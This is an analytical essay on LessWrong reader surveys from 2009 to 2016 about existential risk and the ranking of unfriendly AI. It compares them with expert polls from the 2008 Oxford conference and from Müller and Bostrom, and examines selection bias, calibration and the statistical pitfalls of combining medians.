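The median predicted date of the Singularity moved 23 years later between 2009 and 2014, with most of the change before 2012. Alexander asked for a date in 2012 but did not report the result. In 2013 he had to discard answers from people who had filled the whole field with nines, which moved the median from 2090 to 2089.

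After 2011 he also reworded the question so that respondents had to assume that a Singularity would eventually happen. This could have moved the median in either direction, because people who had given a late year to express doubt could now give an earlier one, while sceptics who would once have left the question blank could now give a late one. The move from 2080 to 2090 may therefore be partly due to the new wording.

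These dates help explain why AI did not receive more votes. In 2013 and 2014, a quarter of those who gave a year for the Singularity chose 2150 or later, so they had little reason to name AI as the most likely disaster before 2100. About a fifth of the 2014 respondents gave no year. But a late Singularity cannot be the whole explanation. At least 589 of the 1,177 people who gave a year in 2014 chose 2090 or earlier. Even if all 244 AI voters were among them, at least 345 people expected a Singularity by 2090 but did not name unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill nearly everyone by 2100.

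## How the readers' estimates compare with experts' figures of the time

After the 2011 survey, one LessWrong reader concluded that the community's view of AI deserved slightly less trust, but nobody could say how much less without an outside opinion. Two other surveys from those years are the obvious comparisons. One was a questionnaire given to participants at the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. In the other, Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 how advanced AI would turn out for humanity. Neither survey asked quite the same questions as the LessWrong surveys.

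### The 2008 conference poll

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that Bostrom directed, held the conference ten months before Alexander published his first LessWrong results. The speakers included specialists on asteroids, influenza, nuclear weapons, insurance and climate change, as well as Yudkowsky and Hanson. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people filled in the questionnaire or what their fields were. There may have been few respondents, since *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason magazine's report on the opening evening, describes the audience as small.

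For each of eight dangers, respondents gave the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everybody. The table shows the median answers, except in the last column, which is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Range for more than 90% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5–10% |
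| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4–30% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 2–10% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1–10% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5–1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05–5% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03–1% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%.

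Sources disagree about the survey's deadline. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) lists the estimates for separate dangers as having no time frame. Aird (2020), who copied the figures into a database of such estimates, thought this was a mistake. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page supports his view, as it says the survey asked for the chance of disasters "occurring before 2100". The deadline is therefore the same as in the LessWrong surveys.

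AI's rank among the experts' eight risks depends on the number of deaths. It ranks seventh for a million deaths, ties for fifth with natural pandemics for a billion, and ties for first with nanotech weapons for extinction. In the LessWrong surveys it came second or third.

AI ranks higher among the risks at larger death tolls because its estimated probability hardly falls. The median estimate for extinction through AI was the same as for a billion deaths from it, whereas for natural pandemics the extinction estimate was a hundred times lower. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his talk, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a second report from the conference. He said that there is nowhere to hide from an unfriendly AI and that people get only one chance to build a friendly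 one.

The LessWrong threshold of 90% of humanity meant about six billion people in 2008. A consistent respondent must consider a billion deaths at least as likely as six billion, and six billion at least as likely as extinction. If the same people answered the questions about a billion deaths and extinction, their median for the LessWrong threshold must therefore lie between the two published medians. Both medians for AI are 5%, so the figure for the LessWrong threshold is also 5%. It could be anything from 2% to 10% for an engineered pandemic, and from 1% to 10% for nuclear war. The Oxford respondents may well have agreed with LessWrong readers that an engineered pandemic was more likely than AI to kill 90% of humanity, even though they thought AI more likely to cause extinction.

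The two groups differed more clearly over nanotech. At Oxford, nanotech weapons tied for the highest estimated risk of extinction. On LessWrong, nanotech came last or next to last in every published tally, always with less than 5% of the votes. One reason may be that the Oxford conference included a talk on nanotech weapons by two people who campaigned on the subject.

The overall figures are almost identical, at 19% for the Oxford respondents and 20% for LessWrong readers (100 minus the median answer to the survival question). But the Oxford figure covers only extinction, while the LessWrong figure also includes disasters that would leave a few hundred million survivors. Including those disasters could only raise the Oxford figure, perhaps by a lot, since the Oxford respondents thought an engineered pandemic was five times as likely to kill a billion people as to cause extinction. The typical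 LessWrong reader was therefore probably more optimistic about the century than the typical conference participant.

### Polls that assumed advanced AI would arrive

The Oxford respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody would build a superintelligent AI before 2100. Two later polls instead told people to assume that advanced AI would exist, then asked about the consequences.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled participants at the institute's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Most of the probability went to the two extremes, and many respondents gave both a high probability, so they did not split into optimists and pessimists.

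In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked a larger and more varied set of people almost the same question. They told respondents to assume that a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. The table gives the mean answers.

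| Group | Answered | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
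| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's headline finding was that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad (13%) or extremely bad (18%) result. The same respondents gave a 52% chance of a good one.

The 18% figure for existential catastrophe depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on general AI gave 72 of the 170 responses and were the most worried. Counting each of the four groups equally would lower the figure to 14%. Weighting them by the number of people invited would give 12%. That last figure assumes that people who did not reply shared the views of those in their group who did, which is doubtful.

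In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the result as around 20% among people in the philosophy of AI and other very speculative fields, and around 7% among ordinary technical researchers. The numbers are right, but the description doesn't fit one of the four groups, the general AI group. Müller and Bostrom also called this group "theoretical" when they discussed the question, although they had written earlier in the paper that the vast majority of its members did technical work. Unlike the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, its members were committed to building general AI, and they had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted.

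### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out what each number measures. Its first two rows come from the LessWrong surveys.

| Source | Figure | Cause | Severity | Deadline | Assumes advanced AI is built? | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong first-choice question, 2011–2014 | 13.5–16.5% | unfriendly AI | more than 90% dead | 2100 | no | share of respondents |
| LessWrong survival question, 2009–2014 | 20% | any | more than 90% dead | 2100 | no | median probability |
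| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 19% | any | extinction | 2100 | no | median probability |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 5% | superintelligent AI | extinction | 2100 | no | median probability |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2% | engineered pandemic | extinction | 2100 | no | median probability |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 1% | nuclear wars | extinction | 2100 | no | median probability |
| Müller and Bostrom | 18% | AI that can do most jobs | existential catastrophe | none | yes | mean probability |

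The LessWrong survival question can fairly be compared with the Oxford figure for extinction from any cause, though extinction is the narrower event. With the same caveat, AI's rank on LessWrong can be compared with its rank at Oxford, because both lists had eight entries. Unlike the LessWrong list, the Oxford questionnaire had no entry for environmental collapse, economic or political collapse, or asteroids, though some respondents wrote in similar dangers.

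The figures most likely to mislead are the 16.5% for LessWrong readers in 2011 and the 18% for experts a year or two later, because their closeness doesn't show that the two groups feared AI equally. The 16.5% is a proportion of people, while the 18% is an average probability that applies only if advanced AI exists, has no deadline and includes disasters that leave everyone alive. Someone who saw no danger because they were certain that nobody would ever build such a machine could still have answered 30% to Müller and Bostrom's question.

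The 18% is also hard to compare with the 5% from Oxford, but a rough conversion is possible. The median respondent in each of Müller and Bostrom's four groups thought it 90% likely that the machine would exist before 2100. Multiplying by 0.9 turns the 18% into about 16%, and the 7% among the Greek researchers and most-cited authors into about 6%, which is close to the Oxford figure. This assumes that any catastrophe would also happen before 2100, and it treats a mean as if it were a median, though the two can differ widely, as they did in the LessWrong survival answers of 2011.

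Beard and colleagues warned about a further problem with calculations like this one. Combining the median answers to two questions can give a very different result from the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people estimate the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. One answers 100% and 0%, another 10% and 10%, and the third 50% and 60%. The medians are 50% and 10%, and multiplying them gives 5%. But the three people's overall estimates are 0%, 1% and 30%, with a median of 1%.

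### A worked example on shares and probabilities

Multiplying the two published means for 2011 gives 5.3%. Multiplying the median chance of catastrophe (20%) by the first-choice share (about 16%) gives about 3%, which looks plausible because it is near the Oxford figure of 5%.

Two invented groups of 25 people show how far off such a product can be. In both groups, everyone thinks there is a 20% chance of a disaster that kills more than 90% of humanity, and four people (16%) tick unfriendly AI. As in the earlier examples, the eight options cover every possibility and at most one disaster can happen.

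In group A, the four people who tick AI rank it first by a small margin. They give it 4% and split the other 16 points evenly among the remaining seven disasters, at about 2.3% each. The other 21 people think an AI catastrophe is impossible this century.

In group B, the four who tick AI are sure it is the only danger and give it all 20 percentage points. The other 21 give 11% to whatever they ticked and 9% to AI.

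| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any such catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| Share who tick unfriendly AI | 16% | 16% |
| Probability of AI catastrophe, people who tick AI | 4% | 20% |
| Probability of AI catastrophe, everybody else | 0% | 9% |
| Group average for AI | 0.64% | 10.76% |
| Group median for AI | 0% | 9% |

For group A the average is (4 × 4 + 21 × 0) ÷ 25 = 0.64%. For group B it is (4 × 20 + 21 × 9) ÷ 25 = 10.76%, nearly seventeen times as high. Alexander's two questions would have produced the same results for both groups, and multiplying those results would give 3.2% for each.

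These are not quite the most extreme cases. With everybody at 20% and the same four AI voters, the average could be anywhere from 0.4% to just under 11.6%. It could be higher if the four were more pessimistic than the rest. If each of them gave AI a 90% chance of killing nearly everyone, they alone would add 14.4 points to the group average, and the median answer to the survival question would still be 80%.

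The real LessWrong readers presumably fell somewhere between the two groups, but the published tallies do not show where. The typical reader could have thought AI much less dangerous than the Oxford respondents did, or nearly twice as dangerous.

### Objections to the experts' figures

The Oxford poll can be criticised, like the LessWrong surveys, for drawing its answers from people who already worried about the subject. LessWrong readers made this criticism themselves, and one thought that people who go to a conference on global catastrophes must have high estimates of doom. The usual reply was that most of the participants worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease and similar dangers, and had no professional reason to favour AI. Their median estimate for AI was still more than a quarter of their median for all causes.

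This reply counters the charge that AI enthusiasts packed the poll, but it does not show that the respondents were experts on AI. An astronomer who has spent years studying comets may be no better than a LessWrong reader at guessing about superintelligence. Another reader made this point, saying that most of the respondents were experts on a single risk and that nobody is an expert on the future in general.

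The Oxford respondents were also not independent of the community's ideas, a weakness that matters more for the comparison with LessWrong. Yudkowsky spoke twice at the conference, once on AI specifically, and Bostrom opened it. If participants filled in the form after the AI talk, which was on the last morning, their 5% estimate may partly reflect Yudkowsky's influence. Beard and colleagues argued that averaging many guesses improves accuracy only if people judge separately, which surveys completed at conferences can rarely guarantee. Aird added that the people who make such estimates have often seen one another's.

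AI did not dominate the conference, however. In his opening remarks, according to *Reason*, Bostrom counted nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotech arms races among the biggest risks. *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post Sandberg wrote a few days after the conference, lists the main existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning disasters nobody has thought of yet. Bioweapons come first in that list, although the median estimate of extinction risk was lower for an engineered pandemic than for AI.

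Sandberg and Bostrom warned of unpacking bias, in which spelling out possible causes raises estimates. They listed eight causes, so the total of 19% may be higher than if they had asked only about extinction. The same bias may have increased the share of LessWrong respondents who chose the two pandemic entries. The LessWrong survival question had no such list, although many respondents would have read the first-choice options on the same form.

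This bias typically makes the separate estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole. That did not happen at Oxford, where the medians for extinction add up to about 16.6%, less than the 19% given for the total. The sum leaves out nuclear wars because they are part of "all wars". The check is weak, since medians need not add up even when each person's estimates are consistent, and the total also had to cover dangers missing from the list. The bias is also unlikely to explain AI's high rank. War, pandemics and nanotech each had at least two entries and AI had one, so unpacking should have raised their estimates more.

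Blank answers could have distorted the figure for AI more than those for most other dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out, but acknowledged that some people may have meant zero. Anyone who thought superintelligence was science fiction might well have skipped that row, while few people would have skipped the one for war. If a third of respondents left the AI row blank to mean zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the answers given, which could be far below 5%.

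Müller and Bostrom had the same problem to a greater degree, because most of the people they invited did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If sceptics like him mostly stayed away, the answers overstate how concerned the field was.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether the people who had not replied held different views. They chose 28 of them at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email, but got only three more responses. Those three did not expect high-level machine intelligence systematically later than the others did, so the check gave no support to the worry. Müller and Bostrom rightly added that three answers are too few for a confident judgement. They also compared only the predicted dates, though one would most expect a sceptic to differ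 on the outcome question.

In a 2020 review, Beard and colleagues recommended structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. At the time, nobody had yet used the technique to put a number on existential risk. Such procedures might improve these estimates only modestly, because nobody can test a forecaster's record on human extinction, and even the best forecasters in a large American project did much worse when forecasting more than a year ahead.

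## Who answered, and what selection does to the results

The LessWrong respondents were volunteers, like the experts polled at conferences, but they had also found the site and kept reading it before taking the survey. This makes it hard to tell whether they learned their opinions of AI on the site or held them before they found it.

Suppose that long-standing readers name unfriendly AI more often than new ones do. There are at least four possible reasons:

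- The site attracted different people at different times, and the early arrivals worried more about AI.
- Readers who found the talk about AI unconvincing left.
- Among those who stayed, readers who cared about AI were more likely to fill in the survey.
- Reading the site changed people's minds.

A single survey records only the answers of people who arrived, stayed and took part, so it cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effects of who arrives, who stays and who takes part. Suppose 50 newcomers join a site and 5 of them think AI the most likely disaster. All 50 stay, and the essays persuade 15 more. At a second site, 200 newcomers join and 20 of them think AI the most likely disaster. Nobody changes their mind, but 150 of the 180 who disagree lose interest and leave. Each site ends up with 50 veterans, 20 of whom name AI. If the next newcomers resemble the earlier ones, a survey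 of either site will find that 10% of new readers and 40% of veterans name AI.

Readers discussed this problem under *2011 Survey Results*. One suggested asking people what they had changed their minds about after reading the Sequences, with a box to tick for religion, cryonics, politics and so on. Another objected that an unticked box could mean either that someone had already agreed with Yudkowsky or that he had failed to convince them. The first reader then conceded that a LessWrong survey probably could not measure the effect of the Sequences, because it would also have to reach people who had read them and not stayed.

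### The people who took the surveys

Most respondents were young men, and about two in five worked in or studied computing. The table combines some of Alexander's categories and rounds the percentages.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Women | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Median age | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Work or study in computing, including AI | 38% | 38% | 42% |
| Work or study in AI | 4% | 3% | 3% |
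| Work or study in medicine | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Lurkers, with or without an account | not asked | 46% | 50% |
| Had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences | 39% | 43% | 45% |
| Had been there since Overcoming Bias | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| Came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel | 18% | 22% | 26% |

The last two rows show a change in how readers found the site. By 2014, nearly twice as many respondents had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online serial novel about rational thinking, as through Overcoming Bias. People who came for the novel may have been less interested in AI than people who had followed Yudkowsky's arguments with Hanson.

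Few of the votes came from professionals in the relevant fields. In 2014, 244 respondents chose unfriendly AI, but only 42 worked in AI or studied it. Similarly, 423 chose one of the two pandemics, but only 61 were in medicine or biology. Working with computers in general seems to have made little difference. A forum member found that 14.4% of people in computing chose unfriendly AI and 23.7% chose the bioengineered pandemic. The figures probably come from the 2012 data, in which case they are within a percentage point of the shares for all respondents.

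### Who did not answer

In 2012, 545 respondents had never written anything on the site and 622 had commented at least once. Vladimir Nesov, a member of the forum, had counted about 1,390 accounts with ten or more comments. Even if all 622 had written that many, the survey would have reached only 45% of those accounts. Alexander concluded that about 800 of the accounts belonged to people who had left the site or had not taken the survey.

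He also distrusted his totals because some people close to the community had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it to them in person. One spent her time in the site's chat channel and another mostly went to meetups. So the survey missed some of the most committed members as well as many casual readers.

Committed members were still more likely to take part repeatedly. About 75% of the 2012 respondents who had posted in the site's main section had taken the previous survey, compared with about 25% of the lurkers. Some of the lurkers had not discovered the site a year earlier, so the threefold difference exaggerates how much more willing the regulars were to answer.

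The way Alexander advertised the survey also favoured regulars. In *2014 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2014), he invited everyone who was reading the post and thought of themselves as a "LWer", whether or not they ever posted. Someone who visited regularly but did not feel like a member could reasonably have thought the invitation was for other people. He also reminded readers of the "ancient tradition" of upvoting anybody who commented to say they had taken the survey, but upvotes are no use to people without accounts. One member, whose settings had hidden the post, found it only because another site had linked to it.

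Fewer people answered the questions towards the end of the 2014 form, and people skipped tricky questions, according to a graph in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), the announcement of a later survey. Of the 1,503 respondents, 1,394 answered the survival question, 1,177 gave a date for the Singularity and 1,011 said how much they had given to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that runs training workshops. Any result that involves these donations therefore leaves out about a third of the respondents.

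### Attachment to the site and the vote for AI

The most direct evidence on how involvement in the community affected the AI vote is a long comment under *2011 Survey Results*. The reader who wrote it had three correlated measures of each respondent's involvement: karma (the site's score for contributions), how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been in the community. The reader put these on a common scale, averaged them into one score and checked whether it was related to answers to 24 other questions. The analysis covered the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question and had written percentages rather than decimals.

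Each difference in the table had a p-value below .01 unless otherwise noted. A p-value below .01 means that if attachment made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

| Question | More attached respondents, compared with less attached ones |
|---|---|
| Likeliest disaster | more likely to name unfriendly AI |
| Humanity reaches 2100 without the catastrophe | lower probability |
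| Date of the Singularity | earlier, and more likely to give one |
| Many worlds, human-caused global warming | higher probability |
| Aliens in the universe, the supernatural, God | lower probability |
| Revival of a frozen person | lower probability |
| Own cryonics plans | more likely to have signed up or to be considering it |
| Religion and morality | more often non-spiritual atheists and consequentialists |
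| Politics | more often libertarian, less often socialist |
| Relationships | less likely to prefer monogamy |
| IQ, as reported by respondents | higher |
| Aliens in our galaxy | slightly lower probability (p = .04) |
| A revealed religion is true | slightly lower probability (p = .11) |
| Someone now alive will reach 1,000 | slightly higher probability (p = .13) |
| We live in a simulation | slightly higher probability (p = .20) |
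| Sex, age, relationship status, sexual orientation, family religion | no difference |

The two results about disasters are unlikely to be due to chance. With 24 questions and a 1% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.24 false positives on average, and the reader found more than a dozen differences. But the comment doesn't give the size of any of them, and among 822 people, a fairly modest difference in the AI vote would pass the test.

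The reader looked more closely at politics and found that almost all of the difference came from time in the community. The reader guessed that Overcoming Bias had been a fairly libertarian blog and that LessWrong had since attracted more people from outside the United States, who were more likely to be socialists. If so, selection could explain a difference that looks like persuasion, without anyone having become a libertarian by reading LessWrong.

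The same is only partly true of AI. When the reader dropped time in the community and used only karma and the Sequences, the political difference disappeared but all the others remained, so the AI vote was not just a leftover from the Overcoming Bias days. People who already worried about AI may still have been keener to read the Sequences, or people who disliked the Sequences may have given up early.

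Comparing the years gives little support to the idea that respondents chose AI mainly because the Sequences had persuaded them. The share of respondents who had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences rose from 39% in 2011 to 43% in 2012, but AI's share of the vote fell. Both rose between 2012 and 2014. The changes are small enough, though, that other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect.

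Cryonics presents a similar puzzle. In 2012 and 2013, Alexander noticed that experienced members thought revival less likely than newcomers did but were much more likely to have signed up. In 2013, experienced members put the chance of revival at 15% on average and newcomers at 21%, yet 13% of the experienced members and none of the newcomers had signed up. Alexander suggested that time on the site might have taught people to take long-odds bets that are worth the price. *LessWrong and cryonics*, which pools answers from all five surveys, raises another possibility, that early members were committed transhumanists (people who want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing) with a good knowledge of statistics, while later ones, especially the Harry Potter readers, were closer to the general public.

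Attachment is hard to measure from the pooled answers. The median karma score was 0 and the highest was 15,000, so the average depends heavily on a few prolific writers. A high score may reflect wasted time as much as useful contributions. More than a third of the 3,920 responses lacked a karma score, a cryonics probability or an answer about signing up for cryonics.

### A "weird" correlation in 2014

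By 2014 the survey included two other signs of attachment to MIRI's cause, namely agreement with its mission and donations to MIRI and CFAR. The survival question had a correlation of −.174 with agreement, among 1,359 people, and −.132 with donations, among 982. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two answers have no straight-line relationship.)

Alexander wrote up the results with help from a collaborator known as Ozy. The write-up describes it as weird that belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with most of the beliefs in the Sequences. One reader, responding to a correlation of −.174, commented "I am so confused." It would be strange if the people who thought MIRI's work most important were the least worried about a catastrophe.

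The misleading heading over the survival figures probably caused the scores to be read the wrong way round, as seems to have happened in 2013. The median and quartiles support this, since they were exactly the same in 2014 as in 2012, when the heading was correct. If the 2014 numbers were chances of catastrophe, the typical respondent would have gone from fairly hopeful to nearly certain of disaster in two years, with all three figures unchanged.

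With the sign read correctly, people who agreed with MIRI's mission gave humanity lower odds of survival, as did people who donated to MIRI. This is unsurprising and agrees with the 2011 analysis, in which the reader explicitly noted that a lower score meant a higher risk.

Answers typed as decimals cannot explain the link between pessimism about survival and agreement with MIRI's mission. A respondent who typed .8 instead of 80 would have seemed to give very low odds to survival, many worlds and cryonics. People who agreed with MIRI gave the last two higher odds than others did.

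The 2014 correlations may also explain an older puzzle. In 2011 Alexander reported that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens and in global warming. In 2014 the survival score had a correlation of .122 with belief in aliens and .096 with belief in human-caused global warming, so the believers were slightly more optimistic. He may have misread the sign in 2011 too. (Respondents who used decimals may have strengthened these two correlations, since they would have had low scores on every question.)

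The correlation does not show that MIRI's supporters were more pessimistic *because* of AI, since the survival question covers every kind of catastrophe. The MIRI question probably had the same wording as in the sister questionnaire, *SSC Survey* (2014), in which Alexander asked readers of his blog how far they agreed that MIRI's mathematical research on friendly AI was very important. If so, agreement is a judgement about the importance of research, not about the likeliest disaster.

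The link with the mission is weak but not trivial, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the survival answers. If the relationship is a straight line, each extra point on the five-point scale goes with about 4 points less confidence in survival, so people who strongly agreed would be about 17 points less confident than people who strongly disagreed. The donation figure is less reliable. At least three-quarters of those who answered had given nothing, and the average gift was $512 with a standard deviation of over $5,500, so a few pessimistic people who gave large amounts could have produced much of the correlation.

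The sister questionnaire could have helped with the problem of selection. Alexander told LessWrong respondents who said they read his blog to skip this questionnaire, so it mostly reached readers of similar material who had not taken the LessWrong survey. But he did not ask them about survival or the most likely disaster.

### If attached readers answer twice as often

Attached readers were more likely to choose AI and probably more likely to answer, so the surveys should overstate how many of the site's readers would have chosen AI. Nobody knows by how much, but invented numbers give an idea of the scale.

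Suppose the site has 10,000 readers, of whom 2,000 are attached to it. Of the attached readers, 30% think AI is the most likely disaster, compared with 12% of the other 8,000. One in five attached readers answers the survey, but only one in ten of the others does.

| | All readers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | 2,000 | 400 |
| Others | 8,000 | 800 |
| Attached readers who choose AI | 600 | 120 |
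| Others who choose AI | 960 | 96 |
| AI's share | 15.6% | 18.0% |

The survey overstates the AI share by 2.4 points. Attached readers are 20% of the readership but a third of the respondents, so they are overrepresented by 13.3 points. They choose AI 18 points more often than other readers do, and 13.3% of 18 points is 2.4 points.

The overstatement also has an upper limit. If attached readers answer at twice the rate of the others, their share of respondents can exceed their share of the readership by at most 17 points, reached when they make up about 41% of readers. With the same 18-point gap in their votes, the survey can overstate AI's share by at most about 3 points. If they answer at three times the rate, the limit rises to nearly 5 points.

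Errors of this size could change second and third place, where the options were often only a point or two apart, but not the bioengineered pandemic's first place. Correcting for an excess of keen AI voters would widen the pandemic's lead. For AI to have been the true favourite among readers in 2012, the survey would have had to miss over 112 more AI voters than pandemic voters. It did miss some committed people, such as Alexander's friends in the chat channel and at the meetups, but it also missed many casual readers.

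The example covers only the difference between respondents and LessWrong readers. The difference between those readers and everybody else is probably much larger.

### Does a community overrate its own subject?

After the 2012 survey, a forum member argued that a community interested in a topic is more likely than any other to consider that topic the most important thing in the world. The member added that LessWrong did not need a majority of AI voters to prove the point, because its AI vote was already very high compared with that of most communities.

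The person who had looked at the votes of respondents in computing replied that more of them chose an engineered pandemic than AI, even though LessWrong discussed pandemics less. If discussing a danger were enough to inflate its vote, they argued, AI should have been ahead.

This is a good answer to the claim that respondents were repeating what Yudkowsky had told them, but a weaker answer to the argument itself, which compares LessWrong with other communities. A vote of 14% could be several times too high and still come second or third. The member who made the argument gave no figures for other communities, so the comparison was a plausible guess.

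Other answers suggest that loyalty to the community's favourite ideas was not overwhelming. Attached members signed up for cryonics more often but gave it lower odds of working, which would be unexpected if involvement simply increased belief. Not every respondent admired the site, either. When Alexander asked for short descriptions of it in 2012, one respondent wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

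Even if the community attracted people who worried about AI, that would not show that they were wrong. Epidemiologists presumably worry about epidemics more than most people do, partly because people who worry choose the job and partly because epidemiologists know more. Selection and knowledge could both have raised AI's share of the vote in the same way, and the surveys cannot separate them. The share was probably higher than it would have been among equally well-informed people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. The vote is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI was, whether the share seems high or low.

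### How good the respondents were with probabilities

Selection would matter less if the respondents were unusually good at estimating probabilities. Alexander tested this by asking them a factual question and how sure they were of their answer. A person is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

In 2011 Alexander asked when Isaac Newton published the *Principia*. The average guess was 1687, the correct year. Respondents were on average 34.3% sure that their guess was close enough, and 41.9% of the guesses were, so the group was somewhat underconfident. Those who said they were more than 50% sure had excellent calibration. Alexander thought the group did much better than the general public had in his earlier experiment, although that experiment used different questions.

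Below 50%, people's stated confidence was much less closely related to their accuracy. People who put 10% were right about as often as people who put 40%. Of those who put 0%, 16.7% were right, and 28.6% of those who put 100% were wrong.

In 2012 he asked for the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman whose theorem on updating probabilities was central to the community's idea of good reasoning. Bayes was born in 1701, and the average guess was about 1767. Only about 16% of respondents came within 20 years, though the average confidence among all respondents was 33.6%, almost the same as the year before. People who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. The 748 people who gave a confidence between 5% and 45% were right about 12% of the time, and their accuracy again barely varied with their confidence.

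Alexander called the results "atrocious" and hoped that lurkers were to blame. He repeated the analysis with about 210 people who had at least two years on the site and 100 karma, and their results looked the same. If readers more attached to the site gave humanity lower odds of survival, this analysis gives no sign that they were better judges.

A single question is a poor test of calibration, however, because everyone may make the same mistake. One reader had worked backwards from Bayes's famous essay, assuming that Bayes was in his thirties when it appeared, but it came out after his death, when he would have been 62. In 2014 Alexander asked ten questions and again found the calibration horrible. But a reader who combined all ten found that people had expected to get an average of 4.79 right and got 4.40, which is only slight overconfidence.

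Averaging does not remove a shared mistake like the one about Bayes, a problem Beard and colleagues saw in polls taken at conferences. Nearly half of the 2014 respondents had read most of Yudkowsky's essays. If the essays exaggerated or understated the danger of AI, surveying more of their readers would not have corrected the error.

Most answers to the survival question were above 50%, the range in which respondents were well calibrated in 2011 but badly overconfident in 2012. If Alexander had asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, most answers would have been small, since the typical respondent gave all disasters together only a 20% chance. In both years, small probabilities were the least informative about whether respondents were right. Readers would also have had no feedback on the AI question, so an average answer of 3% would have been hard to distinguish from one of 8%.

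## The same readers after 2014

In the last published ranking of the disasters, from 2016, a bioengineered pandemic again came first, nuclear war second and unfriendly AI third. No first-choice tally seems to have been published since, so AI is not known to have come first in any year. The surveys continued to ask the survival question after 2016, and the answers became much more pessimistic. The table leaves out two small surveys from 2017 and 2020.

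| | 2014 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,503 | 3,083 | 186 | 558 |
| Rank of unfriendly AI | 2nd | 3rd | not published | not published |
| Survival question, mean | 72.1% | 76.3% | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Survival question, median | 80% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Survival question, middle half of answers | 55–90% | not published | 30–88% | 30–80% |
| Median date of the Singularity | 2090 | 2080 | 2043 | 2040 |

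### The 2016 survey

A member known as JD took over the survey from Alexander in 2016. By then, many regulars had left LessWrong for Alexander's blog, Facebook, Tumblr and chat rooms. JD wanted to find out where they had gone and named the survey after this "diaspora". The announcement, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey*, asked readers to pass the link to friends who were less connected to the site, and Alexander and other bloggers posted it too. Of the 3,083 people who responded, a little over 1,600 finished the form.

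The 2016 survey kept the first-choice question's wording and eight options. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* (2016) reports the votes. The table compares them with the 2014 votes, giving each disaster's share of the people who picked one of the eight.

| Disaster | 2014 votes | 2014 share | 2016 votes | 2016 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 310 | 22.4% | 355 | 23.0% |
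| Nuclear war | 239 | 17.2% | 326 | 21.1% |
| Unfriendly AI | 244 | 17.6% | 271 | 17.6% |
| Environmental collapse | 218 | 15.7% | 252 | 16.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 151 | 10.9% | 136 | 8.8% |
| Pandemic (natural) | 113 | 8.2% | 120 | 7.8% |
| Asteroid | 64 | 4.6% | 64 | 4.2% |
| Nanotech | 47 | 3.4% | 18 | 1.2% |

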